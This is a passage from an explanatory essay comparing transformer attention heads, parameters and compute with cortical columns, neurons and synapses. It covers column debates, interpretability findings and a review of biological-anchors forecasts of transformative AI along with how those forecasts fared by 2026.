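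After his recordings in cats, Mountcastle worked on the touch areas of monkeys, where an electrode inserted at an angle met more mixed responses than one inserted straight down. He later generalised from these areas to the whole neocortex. In *The columnar organization of the neocortex*, he wrote that a shared set of dominant outside connections usually groups modules into a larger entity. In the strongest version of this idea, a visual area differs from a touch area mainly in where its signals come from and go to, and the local circuits do the same thing in both. In *Developing Concepts for Neuroscience*, Haueis and Margulies (2026) describe the goal of this research as finding an anatomically discrete module that performs the same computation everywhere in the neocortex. If such a module exists, it makes sense to add up columns from different areas.

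Jeff Hawkins, who founded the company Numenta, has proposed what that computation could be. *A Framework for Intelligence and Cortical Function Based on Grid Cells* proposes that every column in every cortical region learns complete models of objects. On the usual view, the first region detects simple features, later regions combine them, and only the highest regions represent whole objects. In this proposal, when a fingertip touches a cup, the column that serves the fingertip combines the sensation with an estimate of where on the cup the finger is. As the finger moves, the column stores more of these pairs, which together make up a model of the cup. When the finger later touches an unidentified object, a curved edge alone might fit a cup, a bowl or a lamp, but a handle at a certain distance from the edge rules out the bowl. If several fingers touch the object at once, their columns can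 compare candidates through sideways connections and identify it sooner.

Hawkins, Ahmad and Cui (2017), in *A Theory of How Columns in the Neocortex Enable Learning*, built a network model that learned and recognised objects in this way, and the sideways connections sped up recognition. Hawkins, Leadholm and Clay (2025), in *The Thousand Brains Theory 2.0*, extended the theory to other long-range connections, which they think form a "heterarchy", a network with no single fixed ranking. If they are right, one column does far more than one attention head, since it learns, stores and recognises whole objects. The simulation shows that such a circuit could work, but not that columns throughout the cortex contain one.

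### The dispute over columns

One objection is that stained tissue shows vertical bands of cells but no clear boundaries between columns. Mountcastle suggested that microcolumns are nevertheless separate because their vertical connections are stronger than their horizontal ones, but better methods have not supported this. In data from the cat's visual cortex that Haueis and Margulies discuss, 90 per cent of synapses connect with neurons more than 100 micrometres outside the microcolumn, a distance of at least two microcolumn widths. This fits poorly with Granier and Senn's scheme, in which the essential multiplications take place inside one microcolumn.

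Microcolumns could still be separate in function. *Is the cerebral cortex modular* (1990) sets out a test: cells in the same microcolumn should have more in common with each other than with cells in neighbouring microcolumns. This is hard to maintain in the visual cortex of cats and monkeys, at least for the cells' best-known property, their preference for edges at a certain angle. The preferred angle shifts by only about 10 degrees every 50 micrometres, while each cell responds to a range of 30 degrees or more. Neighbouring microcolumns therefore respond to nearly the same edges, and any one edge activates many microcolumns.

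Supporters of a standard unit also relied on a 1980 study by A. J. Rockel and colleagues, which found roughly the same number of neurons under each patch of cortical surface across areas and species. But *Is the cerebral cortex modular* points out that a constant density fits modules of any size, including microcolumns half or twice the usual width. The density also varies between areas, and the article quotes counts of 44,300 cells per square millimetre in area 4, which controls movement, and 78,400 in area 17, the primary visual cortex.

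Jonathan Horton and Daniel Adams made the best-known attack on the larger columns in their 2005 review *The cortical column: a structure without a function*. *The life of the cortical column* quotes their "disappointing realization that the column may have no function". They relied mainly on comparisons between animals:

- Some primates have ocular dominance columns, in which cells favour input from one eye, and others lack them but see about as well. Even within one species, the squirrel monkey, 30 per cent of the animals examined had none.
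- Rats and squirrels have cells that respond selectively to the angle of an edge, but these cells do not form columns.
- Cats, raccoons and beavers have whiskers but lack barrels, the columns that serve individual whiskers in mice and rats. Guinea pigs have barrels but do not sweep their whiskers back and forth to explore.

If animals can see equally well with and without a type of column, that column isn't necessary for seeing. The rat's visual cortex shows that cells can do the relevant computation without sitting next to similar cells. Cells may still work together in the columns that do exist. But grouping similar cells might just shorten the wiring between them, which would be useful even if the group doesn't compute anything as a unit.

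Pasko Rakic, a specialist in cortical development, gave a less drastic verdict in *Confusing cortical columns* (2008). He thought the cortex's columnar organisation had "never been in doubt", but that the different things called columns varied dramatically in size, cell composition, connections and function. According to the online encyclopedia Citizendium, he was commenting on a study by Suzana Herculano-Houzel and colleagues, which he thought convincingly refuted Rockel's claim that the cortex is uniform. Anyone who multiplies the number of columns by a typical column's capacity therefore needs to say which type of column they mean and whether the figure holds outside the area where it was measured.

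Defenders of the column point to how its neurons respond together. *Columnar connectome*, a 2019 article, argues that the tens of thousands of neurons in a column, though not identical, share a preference, so the right stimulus activates them as a group. Electrodes, optical imaging and high-resolution brain scans all show such responses. But most of this evidence comes from the primate visual cortex. In the primary auditory cortex, several maps of sound features exist only in particular cell layers, so no column of uniform preference runs from top to bottom.

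Another defence keeps the idea of a repeated circuit but drops the column's boundaries. Douglas and Martin (2004) asked whether general lessons can be drawn from neocortical circuits and answered with "an unequivocal yes", because many features of the wiring are common across the neocortex. The "canonical microcircuit" is a diagram of these common connections between types of excitatory and inhibitory cell. It requires neither clear boundaries nor similar responses among neighbouring cells. Haueis and Margulies conclude that seventy years of research have not solved the column's problems, and that neuroscientists should stop treating it as the basic building block. Those who still want a building block could use the canonical microcircuit, although it remains unclear whether the same diagram holds for all mammals. Columns would still be useful for other purposes, such as studying how the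 cortex develops.

### A neuron that takes a deep network to imitate

A neuron has a clearer boundary than a column, but it may not be a safer choice of unit, because one neuron may do the work of a whole artificial network. *Dendrites and Efficiency* describes a 2003 result by Panayiota Poirazi and Bartlett Mel, who needed a network of at least two layers to predict the output of a pyramidal cell. One layer represented the dendritic branches and the other the cell body. They predicted only the cell's average firing rate. In 2021, David Beniaguev, Idan Segev and Michael London took on the harder task of predicting the timing of each spike and the voltage at the cell body, millisecond by millisecond.

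Beniaguev and colleagues sent random input to the synapses of a detailed computer simulation of a rat's layer 5 pyramidal cell, then trained artificial networks to predict the cell's output from that input. The networks needed five to eight layers to match it closely. One with seven layers of 128 units reached an AUC of about 0.99, where AUC is the chance that the network gives a higher score to a randomly chosen millisecond with a spike than to one without. The score is very good, but the imitation is not perfect. If a cell fires once a second, false alarms in 1 per cent of the silent milliseconds would produce about ten false spikes for every real one.

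Most of the need for depth came from NMDA receptors, which Mumford wanted to use for comparing tokens. These receptors make the effect of one synapse depend on activity at neighbouring synapses. When Beniaguev and colleagues removed them from the simulation, a network with one hidden layer was enough. *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons* applied the same method to simulated human cells. With 128 units per layer, networks of every depth tested predicted an upper-layer human neuron less accurately than its rat counterpart. The human cell has larger, more branched dendrites and a steeper NMDA response.

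These experiments measure how hard it is for one type of network to copy a cell, but they do not show that the brain needs everything the network had to copy. A network might need several layers to reproduce every fluctuation of a transistor's voltage, although a digital circuit uses the transistor only as a switch. Random input could also put a neuron into states that are rare in a living animal.

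Better evidence would be a neuron that solves a problem too hard for a simple artificial neuron, which adds up weighted inputs and applies a threshold. One such problem is "exclusive or", in which the cell must respond to either of two inputs but not to both. *Dendrites and Efficiency* cites experiments in which calcium channels gave dendrites this ability. The electrical pulses in these dendrites are largest when the input just reaches the threshold and shrink as it gets stronger, so two inputs can have less effect than one. A neuron can therefore do more than a single artificial neuron, but exclusive or requires only one hidden layer, not seven.

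### Heads with a clear job

Attention heads have well-defined boundaries. Each has its own matrices, and a programmer can switch off exactly one. Researchers have also found a clear function for some heads. The standard example is the induction head, which Catherine Olsson and colleagues described in 2022. If "Harry Potter" appears in a text and "Harry" comes up again later, an induction head makes "Potter" more likely as the next token.

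This takes two steps. In an earlier layer, another head adds information to each token's vector about the token before it, so the vector for "Potter" records that "Harry" came before it. When the model reaches the second "Harry", the induction head's query matches that record, and the head attends to "Potter" and copies it forward as a prediction. Disabling induction heads makes the model much worse at this kind of completion, which shows that they help cause the behaviour. But the induction head can find "Potter" only because of what the earlier head did, so the two heads perform the computation together.

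*Attention heads of large language models*, a 2025 survey, sorts specialised heads into a four-stage scheme inspired by human thinking. Such a scheme necessarily leaves out heads with no known role. An earlier attempt to interpret the heads of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, failed for more than 90 per cent of them. Other heads have several roles. "Successor heads", for example, turn "Monday" into "Tuesday" and "1" into "2", but He, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* that they also help with acronyms, copying and comparing numbers.

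*Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?* (Michel, Levy and Neubig, 2019) found that a large percentage of attention heads could be removed from trained models without much loss of performance, and that some layers needed only one head. This test can miss a head that matters only for rare inputs, and the remaining heads may compensate for those removed. The paper also found preliminary evidence that having many heads helps a model during training, so the removed heads may have been useful then. Even so, the number of heads in a trained model overstates how many separate jobs it needs them for.

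### Jobs that several heads share

Many heads are hard to interpret because models store information in overlapping form. A vector of 512 numbers can point in at most 512 directions that are exactly perpendicular to one another, but in far more that are nearly perpendicular. If most features of a text, such as "this is a French word", are absent most of the time, a model can give each feature one of these nearly perpendicular directions and rarely confuse them. Researchers call this superposition. *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026), a survey of attention methods, notes that superposition makes it hard to isolate what a head passes from one token to another. A head may also take part in several jobs, and a job may need several heads.

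He and colleagues tried to separate these jobs. For each attention layer of a trained model, they trained a substitute with many more, much simpler heads to reproduce the layer's output from the same input. In Pythia-160M, a small research model, about 6,000 simple heads replaced the 12 ordinary ones in each layer, with 64 active for each token. A simple head can add only one fixed direction to a token's vector, in varying strength, whereas an ordinary head can add any mixture of 64 directions.

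About a quarter of the simple heads did work that several ordinary heads had shared. One of them predicts "you" after a word like "thank" if the same pair has appeared earlier in the text. Two ordinary heads in one layer had each done about half of that work. The method also separated a calculation into specific parts. When the larger model Llama-3.1-8B reads "36+62=", three simple heads fetch the first number. One responds to numbers from 27 to 43, another to numbers ending in 4, 5 or 6, and a third to numbers ending in 6, 7 or 8, so 36 is the only number that fits all three.

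However, He and colleagues chose the number 6,000 before training, so it is not a count of the natural units in each Pythia layer. Groups of 64 simple heads also share their queries and keys, which leaves only 96 independent ways of deciding where to attend. The training required most of the simple heads to be inactive for any given token, which encourages narrow roles. The results show that the original heads are not the smallest meaningful parts, but they don't establish how many such parts there are.

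*Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* (2026) looks for smaller parts inside a head. A standard technique called singular value decomposition splits the attention score, in Mumford's simplified form, into a sum:

x·M·yᵀ = Σ σₖ (x·uₖ)(y·vₖ)

Each term multiplies how far x points in one direction, uₖ, by how far y points in another, vₖ, and σₖ sets the term's weight. With keys of length 64, a head has at most 64 terms. The study found that these directions line up with the model's features. As Pythia trained, fewer terms generally came to account for the attention between two tokens. A head thus resembles a bundle of channels, with only a few in use at a time. The Pythia heads tested belonged to a circuit researchers had already identified, so the pattern may be weaker in heads without a known role. Pythia and GPT-2 are also far smaller than today's leading models, whose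 heads may divide computation differently.

### Predicting brain activity from individual heads

If attention heads do at least partly different work, the work of some heads might resemble that of particular brain regions. Kumar, Sumers and colleagues tested this in *Shared functional specialization in transformer-based language models and the human brain* (2024), using brain scans of 63 people listening to stories. Eighteen heard two stories, and the other 45 heard a different one lasting about 13 minutes. The scanner took an image every 1.5 seconds using functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks brain activity through changes in blood oxygen. The team divided the cortex into 1,000 patches and averaged the signal within each.

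They then ran the transcripts through BERT, a 2018 transformer with 12 layers of 12 heads. For each image, BERT received the words spoken during those 1.5 seconds and the preceding 30 seconds of the story. Each of the 144 heads produced a list of 64 numbers. The team fitted a regression on part of a story to predict each patch's activity from these lists, then tested it on the rest. They scored the predictions by their correlation with actual activity, relative to how well the listeners' responses agreed with one another. The regression also accounted for speech rate and speech sounds, so a head could not score well just by tracking how fast someone talked.

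All heads together predicted brain activity better than grammatical labels did in most language regions, and about as well as BERT's full token vectors. Kumar and colleagues then compared individual heads by the weight the regression gave each one in each patch. Two underlying patterns accounted for 92 per cent of the variation in these weights. One of them correlated at 0.65 with how far back in the text a head tends to look, which means that look-back distance accounts for about 42 per cent of the differences between heads along that pattern. Heads that look back further had more weight in prefrontal regions and the front of the left temporal lobe, which earlier research suggested combine information over longer stretches of a story.

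As a control, the team shuffled the regression weights among the heads of each layer. The two main patterns then accounted for only 17 per cent of the variation, and the highest correlation with look-back distance fell to 0.26, so how BERT groups its numbers into heads matters. GPT-2 showed similar trends, with a correlation of 0.77 for look-back distance. In a separate test, heads with more information about grammatical relations, such as which noun is a verb's object, tended to predict the angular gyrus and middle frontal gyrus better. The link was weak in Broca's area, which many researchers associate with grammar. It vanished in an untrained copy of BERT, so it depends on what a model learns and not just on its architecture.

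*Making sense of transformer success* calls correlations of this kind surprising, because nobody designed the transformer's mechanisms to resemble language processing in the brain. But such correlations can arise without a shared mechanism. A brain region that follows a story over several sentences and a head that looks back several sentences will carry related information even if they obtain it differently. Kumar and colleagues say their measures are not mechanistic models of the cortex, and they found no one-to-one match between heads, grammatical relations and cortical areas. Their method was too coarse to detect an attention head in a microcolumn. Dividing 16 billion cortical neurons among 1,000 patches gives an average of about 16 million neurons, or 160,000 microcolumns, per patch. Each brain image also covers almost four words.

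### What is left to count

In the brain, neurons and synapses are distinct physical units, even if one neuron can compute what would take several artificial ones. Microcolumns are a physical feature of cortical tissue, and larger columns are groupings based on how cells respond in some areas of some species, but there is little evidence that either is a standard processing unit. There is better evidence that the canonical microcircuit is a repeated pattern, but it has no boundaries, so nobody can count how many a brain contains.

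A transformer is built from parameters and attention heads, which can be counted exactly. Some heads have an identifiable function, but many functions use only a few directions inside a head or require a circuit of several heads, and the number of such directions and circuits depends on the method used to find them. A ratio of heads to microcolumns therefore compares numbers of parts, not amounts of computation.

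## How large is the gap if one counts heads, columns, synapses or operations?

GPT-3 is a good model for comparing these units because OpenAI published its dimensions. It dates from 2020 and is far weaker than the best models of 2026. It has 175 billion parameters and 96 layers of 96 attention heads, or 9,216 in total. Each token's vector has 12,288 entries, and each query, key and value vector has 128. The model can take in 2,048 tokens at once, about three pages of text.

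### Heads against columns and areas

A cortex with 200 million microcolumns has about 22,000 for every attention head in GPT-3. That microcolumn count assumes 20 billion cortical neurons, and assuming 16 billion instead lowers the ratio to about 17,000.

If a head corresponds to a whole cortical area, as Granier and Senn propose, GPT-3 has more heads than a person has areas. The most widely used map shows 360 areas, and GPT-3 has 26 times that many heads. Korbinian Brodmann's 1909 map shows about 50 areas per hemisphere, which makes the ratio about 90.

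Granier and Senn also estimated that a head in the rodent barrel cortex would take up 100,000 neurons. The human cortex has enough neurons for 160,000 groups of that size, 17 times the number of heads in GPT-3. But each group could handle only 33 tokens, because their circuit needs a separate microcolumn for every pair of tokens. With 2,048 tokens, each attending only to itself and to earlier ones, there are 2.1 million pairs, and one head would need 210 million neurons. The cortex has room for 76 heads of that kind, and GPT-3 has about 120 times as many, so whether the brain or GPT-3 is larger by this count depends on the length of the text.

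Westerhoff and colleagues compare cortical areas with layers, which gives 360 areas against 96 layers. For König and Negrello, a macrocolumn carries one token, so the number of macrocolumns should be compared with the number of tokens a model can hold. Two to four million macrocolumns are 1,000 to 2,000 times GPT-3's 2,048 tokens. For a model that takes in 100,000 tokens, the factor falls to between 20 and 40, although such a model need not have more heads than GPT-3.

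### What one head contains

Each head in GPT-3 has a query, a key and a value matrix of 12,288 × 128 numbers, plus an equally large share of the matrix that combines the heads' outputs:

4 × 12,288 × 128 ≈ 6.3 million parameters

A microcolumn of 100 neurons has about 485,000 synapses if each neuron has 4,850, the average that Mahon gives for part of the temporal lobe. The tissue that Shapson-Coe and colleagues imaged leads to nearly the same figure. A strand 40 micrometres wide and 2.6 millimetres long has a volume of 0.0033 cubic millimetres, and at 150 million synapses per cubic millimetre it would contain about 490,000. A GPT-3 head thus has about 13 times as many parameters as a microcolumn has synapses, a difference that is hidden when the two are treated as equivalent units.

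Counting heads also leaves out most of the model. The heads hold 58 billion of GPT-3's 175 billion parameters, or a third. The feedforward networks hold 116 billion, and nearly all the rest store the vectors for the vocabulary.

The number of heads is partly a design choice. OpenAI could have given each layer 192 heads, each with queries, keys and values of 64 entries. The matrices would have had the same total size, but the model would have had 18,432 heads, halving the gap to the microcolumns.

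### Parameters against synapses

Comparing parameters with synapses avoids having to decide where one column ends and the next begins. Sixteen billion neurons with 4,850 synapses each give 78 trillion synapses for the cortex. Multiplying the cortex's volume by the synapse density in the imaged sample gives 62 to 78 trillion. Other estimates reach 150 trillion, while a cautious assumption of 1,000 synapses per neuron gives only 16 trillion. The cortex therefore has between 90 and 860 times as many synapses as GPT-3 has parameters, with a middle value of about 440.

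By one estimate, a synapse's strength carries about five bits of information. OpenAI used 16 bits for each parameter, but engineers can often compress a trained model to 8 bits or fewer per parameter with little loss. Comparing 5 bits per synapse with 8 bits per parameter lowers the middle ratio from 440 to about 280. However, the brain also stores information in which neurons it connects, and picking one target among 16 billion neurons takes about 34 bits. Adding those 34 bits to 16 bits for the synapse's strength, and comparing the total with 16 bits per parameter, raises the ratio to about 1,400. Neither ratio measures how much the stored information helps with a task. Boaz Barak, in *Injecting some numbers into the AGI debate* (2022), saw no reason to expect artificial networks and brains to have the same ability per parameter.

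Only part of the cortex deals with language, so it may be fairer to compare a language model with that part alone. Broca's and Wernicke's areas, the traditional language regions, correspond to about three of Brodmann's 50 areas, or 6 per cent. If neurons were spread evenly across the areas, these regions would have 960 million, though lower estimates start at 400 million. At 1,000 synapses per neuron, they have 0.4 to 1 trillion synapses, only two to six times as many as GPT-3 has parameters. Google's PaLM, a 2022 model with 540 billion parameters, falls within that range. By this count, transformers had grown as large as the brain's language areas by 2022, about when they began to write fluently.

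The match depends on the low figure for synapses per neuron. With Mahon's average, the language areas have 11 to 27 times as many synapses as GPT-3 has parameters. The match also doesn't hold for other abilities. The auditory cortex makes up perhaps 7 per cent of the cortex, which would give it about 1.1 trillion synapses at 1,000 per neuron. OpenAI's speech recogniser Whisper has about 1.5 billion parameters, some 700 times fewer, and transcribes speech nearly as well as people do. The auditory cortex also locates sounds, follows music and picks out one voice in a crowd, which could explain the mismatch. But the language comparison has the opposite problem, because GPT-3 answers questions about physics and law, and people probably don't keep all of that knowledge in Broca's and Wernicke's areas.

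The gap can also be estimated from the size of the artificial network needed to replace a microcolumn. One informal guess is that a small transformer with 10,000 to 100,000 parameters could supply 80 to 90 per cent of a microcolumn's effective capacity. Replacing 200 million microcolumns this way would take 2 to 20 trillion parameters, 11 to 110 times as many as GPT-3 has. Nobody has built such a replacement, and the guess works out to only 100 to 1,000 parameters per neuron. Beniaguev and colleagues closely imitated a single neuron with a network whose layers had 128 units each, and fully connecting just two such layers takes more than 16,000 parameters. The guess can be right only if most of the neuron's behaviour that this network reproduced does not matter to what a microcolumn contributes.

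### Operations per second

A parameter count measures a network's size, but not how much computation it does. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith (2020) estimated that power in FLOP per second. He consulted more than 30 experts for the report, which he wrote for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that wanted to know when advanced AI might arrive.

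He gave most weight to estimates based on the brain's mechanisms. In round numbers, a brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, each receives a signal 0.1 to 1 times a second, and modelling the effect of one signal takes 1 to 100 FLOP. Multiplying these gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP per second. Working out when each neuron fires takes another 100 to a million FLOP per second for each of some 10¹¹ neurons, which gives about the same range.

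Carlsmith also scaled up from artificial systems that perform some functions of the retina or the visual cortex, but trusted the results less because it is unclear how much of the biological function those systems reproduce. He derived an upper limit from Landauer's principle, a physical law that sets the minimum energy needed to erase a bit. At body temperature, the roughly 20 watts a brain uses could power at most about 7 × 10²¹ erasures a second. He concluded that 10¹⁵ FLOP per second was more likely than not enough to match the brain's performance, given the right software, and put the chance that more than 10²¹ is required at under 10 per cent. He called the numbers back-of-the-envelope calculations and warned that they leave out memory, communication and training.

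GPT-3 performs about two operations per parameter for each token, or 3.5 × 10¹¹ FLOP. People speak at roughly 200 tokens a minute, according to Barak, and at that speed GPT-3 uses 1.2 × 10¹² FLOP per second. Carlsmith's central estimate for the brain is about 860 times higher, and his range runs from 9 to 86,000 times higher. These ratios depend on the choice of speaking speed, which is arbitrary. At 100 tokens a second, the same model would use 3.5 × 10¹³ FLOP per second, which is within Carlsmith's range, but it would be no more intelligent.

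The gap is smaller for the total computation used in learning. At 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, a brain would perform about 10²⁴ FLOP in its first 32 years (a billion seconds). Training GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP, a third as much.

### Newer and undisclosed models

Some developers have published the dimensions of later models, including Meta for Llama 3.1 and the Chinese company Moonshot AI for Kimi K2. For GPT-5, *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* (2026) gives figures that its author got from an AI model. The figure for training computation originally comes from the research group Epoch AI, but the figure for the model's size is a guess based on its price and speed.

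| Model | Parameters | Attention heads | Training computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 175 billion | 9,216 | 3 × 10²³ FLOP |
| PaLM (2022) | 540 billion | 5,664 | 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Llama 3.1 (2024) | 405 billion | 16,128 | 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| Kimi K2 (2025) | 1 trillion, 32 billion used per token | 3,904 | about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| GPT-5 (2025) | Undisclosed; guess of 1–2 trillion, about 100 billion used per token | Undisclosed | Undisclosed; estimate of 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
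| Leading models of late 2026 | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |

Kimi K2 and probably GPT-5 use only a fraction of their parameters for each token. If the cortex has 78 trillion synapses, it has 78 times as many synapses as Kimi K2 has parameters, and about 2,400 times as many as Kimi K2 has active parameters. The gap for active parameters is larger than GPT-3's. Kimi K2 also has fewer than half as many attention heads as GPT-3, although it is much more capable.

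Matching the cortex synapse for synapse would have been extremely expensive at 2022 prices. Barak reasoned that a larger model also needs proportionally more training text, so training cost grows with the square of model size. He estimated $50 billion for a model with 10 trillion parameters and $5 trillion for one with 100 trillion.

### From a brain to a date

In 2020, Ajeya Cotra, also at Open Philanthropy, used estimates like Carlsmith's to forecast when developers would be able to afford the computation needed to train transformative AI. In a 2021 AXRP interview, *Forecasting Transformative AI*, she defined this as AI that makes the economy grow ten times faster, so that it doubles every two and a half years instead of every 25. This demanding standard concerns AI's effects, not its resemblance to a person.

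Cotra used six quantities from biology, her "biological anchors", as guesses at the computation required. Epoch AI's explanation lists them:

- The lifetime anchor is the computation that a brain performs from birth to age 32.
- The evolution anchor is the computation performed by all animals since the first neurons.
- Three neural-network anchors start from a network about as powerful as the brain and estimate the cost of training it.
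- The genome anchor takes the number of parameters from the amount of information in human DNA.

The neural-network anchors got the most weight. They multiply three numbers:

training computation = FLOP per second of thinking × seconds per training example × number of examples

Cotra estimates training compute by multiplying three numbers. The first is the brain's rate of computation, for which Cotra's central value of 10¹⁶ FLOP per second is ten times Carlsmith's. The second is the "horizon", the time it takes to find out whether a change to the system made it better or worse. The third is the number of training examples, which grows with the number of parameters and would be about 10¹³ for a network of 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters. If the horizon is one second, as it may be for predicting a word, the product is 10²⁹ FLOP. A horizon of an hour gives about 4 × 10³², and a year gives about 3 × 10³⁶.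 The horizon, which measurements of the brain do not provide, can therefore change the answer by more than seven orders of magnitude (factors of ten).

Cotra gave the lifetime anchor only 5 per cent of the weight and raised its median to about 10²⁸ FLOP, partly because engineered devices tend to be less efficient than natural ones. She reserved another 10 per cent for the possibility that all six anchors were too low. To turn these estimates into dates, she projected how quickly computation would become cheaper, how much more developers would spend on it, and how far improved algorithms would reduce the amount needed.

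Cotra estimated a 10 per cent chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50 per cent by 2052 and almost 80 per cent by 2100, according to *Biological Anchors* (2022), an essay on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten. Other reasonable inputs gave very different odds. *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* gives her estimates for 2036 as 2 per cent on conservative assumptions, 18 per cent on her best guess and 45 per cent on aggressive assumptions.

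### A check with bees

If computation is a sensible common unit, it should also work for smaller brains. An intern at Open Philanthropy tested this on honeybees, using a 2004 experiment. Each bee saw a picture in a maze and then had to choose which of four other pictures belonged to the same category, such as landscapes or plant stems. The bees were right about 60 per cent of the time, against 25 per cent by chance. The intern compared them with an artificial network that had to sort small images into five categories after seeing one example of each. The network was right 72.8 per cent of the time.

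A bee has about a million neurons and a billion synapses. The part of its brain that handles vision and learning is estimated by Carlsmith's method to perform 4 × 10⁹ FLOP per second. If a bee takes five seconds to choose, it uses 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP, while the network used 2 × 10⁷, so the network was about 1,000 times more efficient. If transformative AI had the same advantage over the human brain, Cotra's median date for its arrival would move from about 2050 to 2035, but the intern advised moving it only to 2045.

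The comparison favours the network, which only classified images, while the bee was also flying, navigating and looking for food. The five seconds are a guess. One reader of the study thought a fair correction would reduce the factor of 1,000 to about 20. The intern saw the result as mild support for the anchors, because a factor of 1,000 was comparable to the uncertainty in the estimates. But this is a weak test, because a method can pass it while being wrong by a factor of 1,000.

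### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher known for his warnings about superintelligence, argued in 2021 that such anchors give forecasters almost no information. In his view, the computation needed for human-level AI depends on how much developers know about building minds. Developers who knew nothing might have to repeat evolution, while those who knew enough could use far less computation than a brain. We therefore can't infer how much computation the first successful AI will need from how much the brain uses, just as we can't infer how much power it will draw from the brain's 20 watts.

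He supported this with differences in hardware. A neuron rarely fires more than 200 times a second, so the brain has to do an enormous number of things at once, whereas a chip can perform billions of steps one after another. He also pointed to the roboticist Hans Moravec, who in 1988 estimated the brain's power at 10¹³ operations per second and expected supercomputers to reach that speed, and AI to match people, by about 2010. Supercomputers had passed that speed by 2002, but AI had not matched people by 2010.

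Cotra's colleague Holden Karnofsky replied in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* (2021) that the report did not assume AI would arrive by the route whose cost it estimated. He argued that once developers can afford one workable route, somebody will take it or a cheaper one, so the estimate is a soft upper bound, and a new invention would only make AI arrive sooner. He also thought Moravec's forecast of 2010 to 2020 was impressively good for one made decades in advance, compared with the common assumption that nothing of the kind would happen.

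The upper bound holds only if the method it assumes works, and Yudkowsky doubted that too. He suspected a GPT-style network scaled up to the size of a brain would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3. Karnofsky thought something fairly close to GPT could probably succeed, given brain-scale computation and decades of further innovation. Both positions therefore depended on judgements about scaling, which counting synapses could not settle.

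### How the forecasts have fared

By December 2026 the economy was not doubling every two and a half years, so transformative AI in Cotra's sense had not arrived. Her forecast for 2031 could not yet be judged, but her inputs are easier to assess. In 2022 she moved her median from 2050 to 2040 (Stein-Perlman, 2022, *Ajeya's TAI timeline shortened from 2050 to 2040*). In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) gave a 35 per cent chance of transformative AI by 2036, about twice her earlier figure. Her reasons included surprisingly fast AI progress and the possibility that short-horizon training would be enough.

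In February 2026, Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* traced the main error in Cotra's forecast to the growth rates. She had expected effective computation, which counts better algorithms as extra hardware, to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. Her forecasts for spending and chip prices were close. But she had expected algorithms to become about 1.3 times as efficient each year, mainly on the evidence of one study of image recognition, and they became 3 times as efficient. On a logarithmic scale, the underestimate of algorithmic progress accounts for about three quarters of the error.

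Suppose training compute must grow by twelve orders of magnitude from its 2020 level, roughly the increase Astral Codex Ten describes. This takes about 22 years if compute grows 3.6-fold a year, and about 12 years if it grows 10.7-fold. The full models, which let growth rates change over time, show a similar effect. Tom Davidson's 2023 version, which added AI that speeds up AI research, had a median of 2043. When John Crox put in the measured rates, the median moved to 2030.

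According to Astral Codex Ten, the highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel out, and keeping only a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days barely changes the date. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* objects that this makes the method look worse. Nematode worms account for more than 90 per cent of the computation in the evolution anchor, although their nervous systems have no obvious bearing on how hard it is to train an AI. Averaging several estimates reduces random errors, but it doesn't help if the estimates measure the wrong things.

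Yudkowsky was right that a large part of the answer depended on advances in knowledge, and that AI was likely to come before the 2050s. The saturation he suspected has not appeared. Models have gone far beyond GPT-3, though through reinforcement learning and long chains of thought as well as larger training runs. Nobody has trained an unmodified GPT the size of a brain. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* counts the extra computation at inference time as the kind of shift Yudkowsky had in mind. According to Astral Codex Ten, this shift is too small to explain Cotra's error.

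### What the spread means for a forecast

The table collects the ratios for GPT-3. The last column shows which side is larger, and by how much.

| What one counts | GPT-3 | Human brain | Larger side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and microcolumns | 9,216 | 200 million | Brain, 22,000 times |
| Heads and groups of 100,000 neurons | 9,216 | 160,000 | Brain, 17 times |
| Heads and cortical areas | 9,216 | 360 | GPT-3, 26 times |
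| Heads that can handle 2,048 tokens | 9,216 | Room for 76 | GPT-3, 120 times |
| Layers and cortical areas | 96 | 360 | Brain, 4 times |
| Tokens held at once and macrocolumns | 2,048 | 2–4 million | Brain, 1,000–2,000 times |
| Parameters and cortical synapses | 175 billion | 16–150 trillion | Brain, 90–860 times |
| Parameters and synapses in language areas | 175 billion | 0.4–4.7 trillion | Brain, 2–27 times |
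| Parameters, with a small transformer per microcolumn | 175 billion | 2–20 trillion | Brain, 11–110 times |
| FLOP per second at speaking speed | 1.2 × 10¹² | 10¹³–10¹⁷ | Brain, 9–86,000 times |
| FLOP for training and for 32 years of life | 3 × 10²³ | About 10²⁴ | Brain, 3 times |

The two extremes differ by a factor of about ten million. We can't extrapolate a date when models will have as many heads as the brain has microcolumns, because head counts have not grown steadily. Kimi K2 has fewer heads than GPT-3. Growth of 10.7-fold a year would close the 22,000-fold gap between heads and microcolumns in a little over four years, but that rate is for effective training computation. GPT-3 also had far more heads than the brain has areas and was nowhere near human level, so passing the brain on that count does not predict human-level cognition.

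Parameters and training computation are better units for a forecast because researchers have measured how a transformer's prediction error falls as they grow. The brain is then used only to set the target, for which Carlsmith's plausible range spans four orders of magnitude. If training computation rises with the square of a network's size, as Barak assumed, that range becomes eight orders of magnitude of training computation. Growth that large would take about eight years at the recent rate, or 14 at the rate Cotra expected. Doubts about horizons and future algorithms add further uncertainty. A date based on brain size therefore needs a margin of many years, and it still assumes that a large enough transformer would learn to do what a brain does.

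## How does a token differ from a word that a person hears or reads?

What a network can learn depends on its input as well as its size. A language model learns from tokens, which a tokenizer forms by counting which characters occur together, while a word has a sound, a grammatical role and a meaning for anyone who knows it. Despite these differences, people who compare a model's training with a person's experience often treat a token as roughly a word, and in English the two counts are close.

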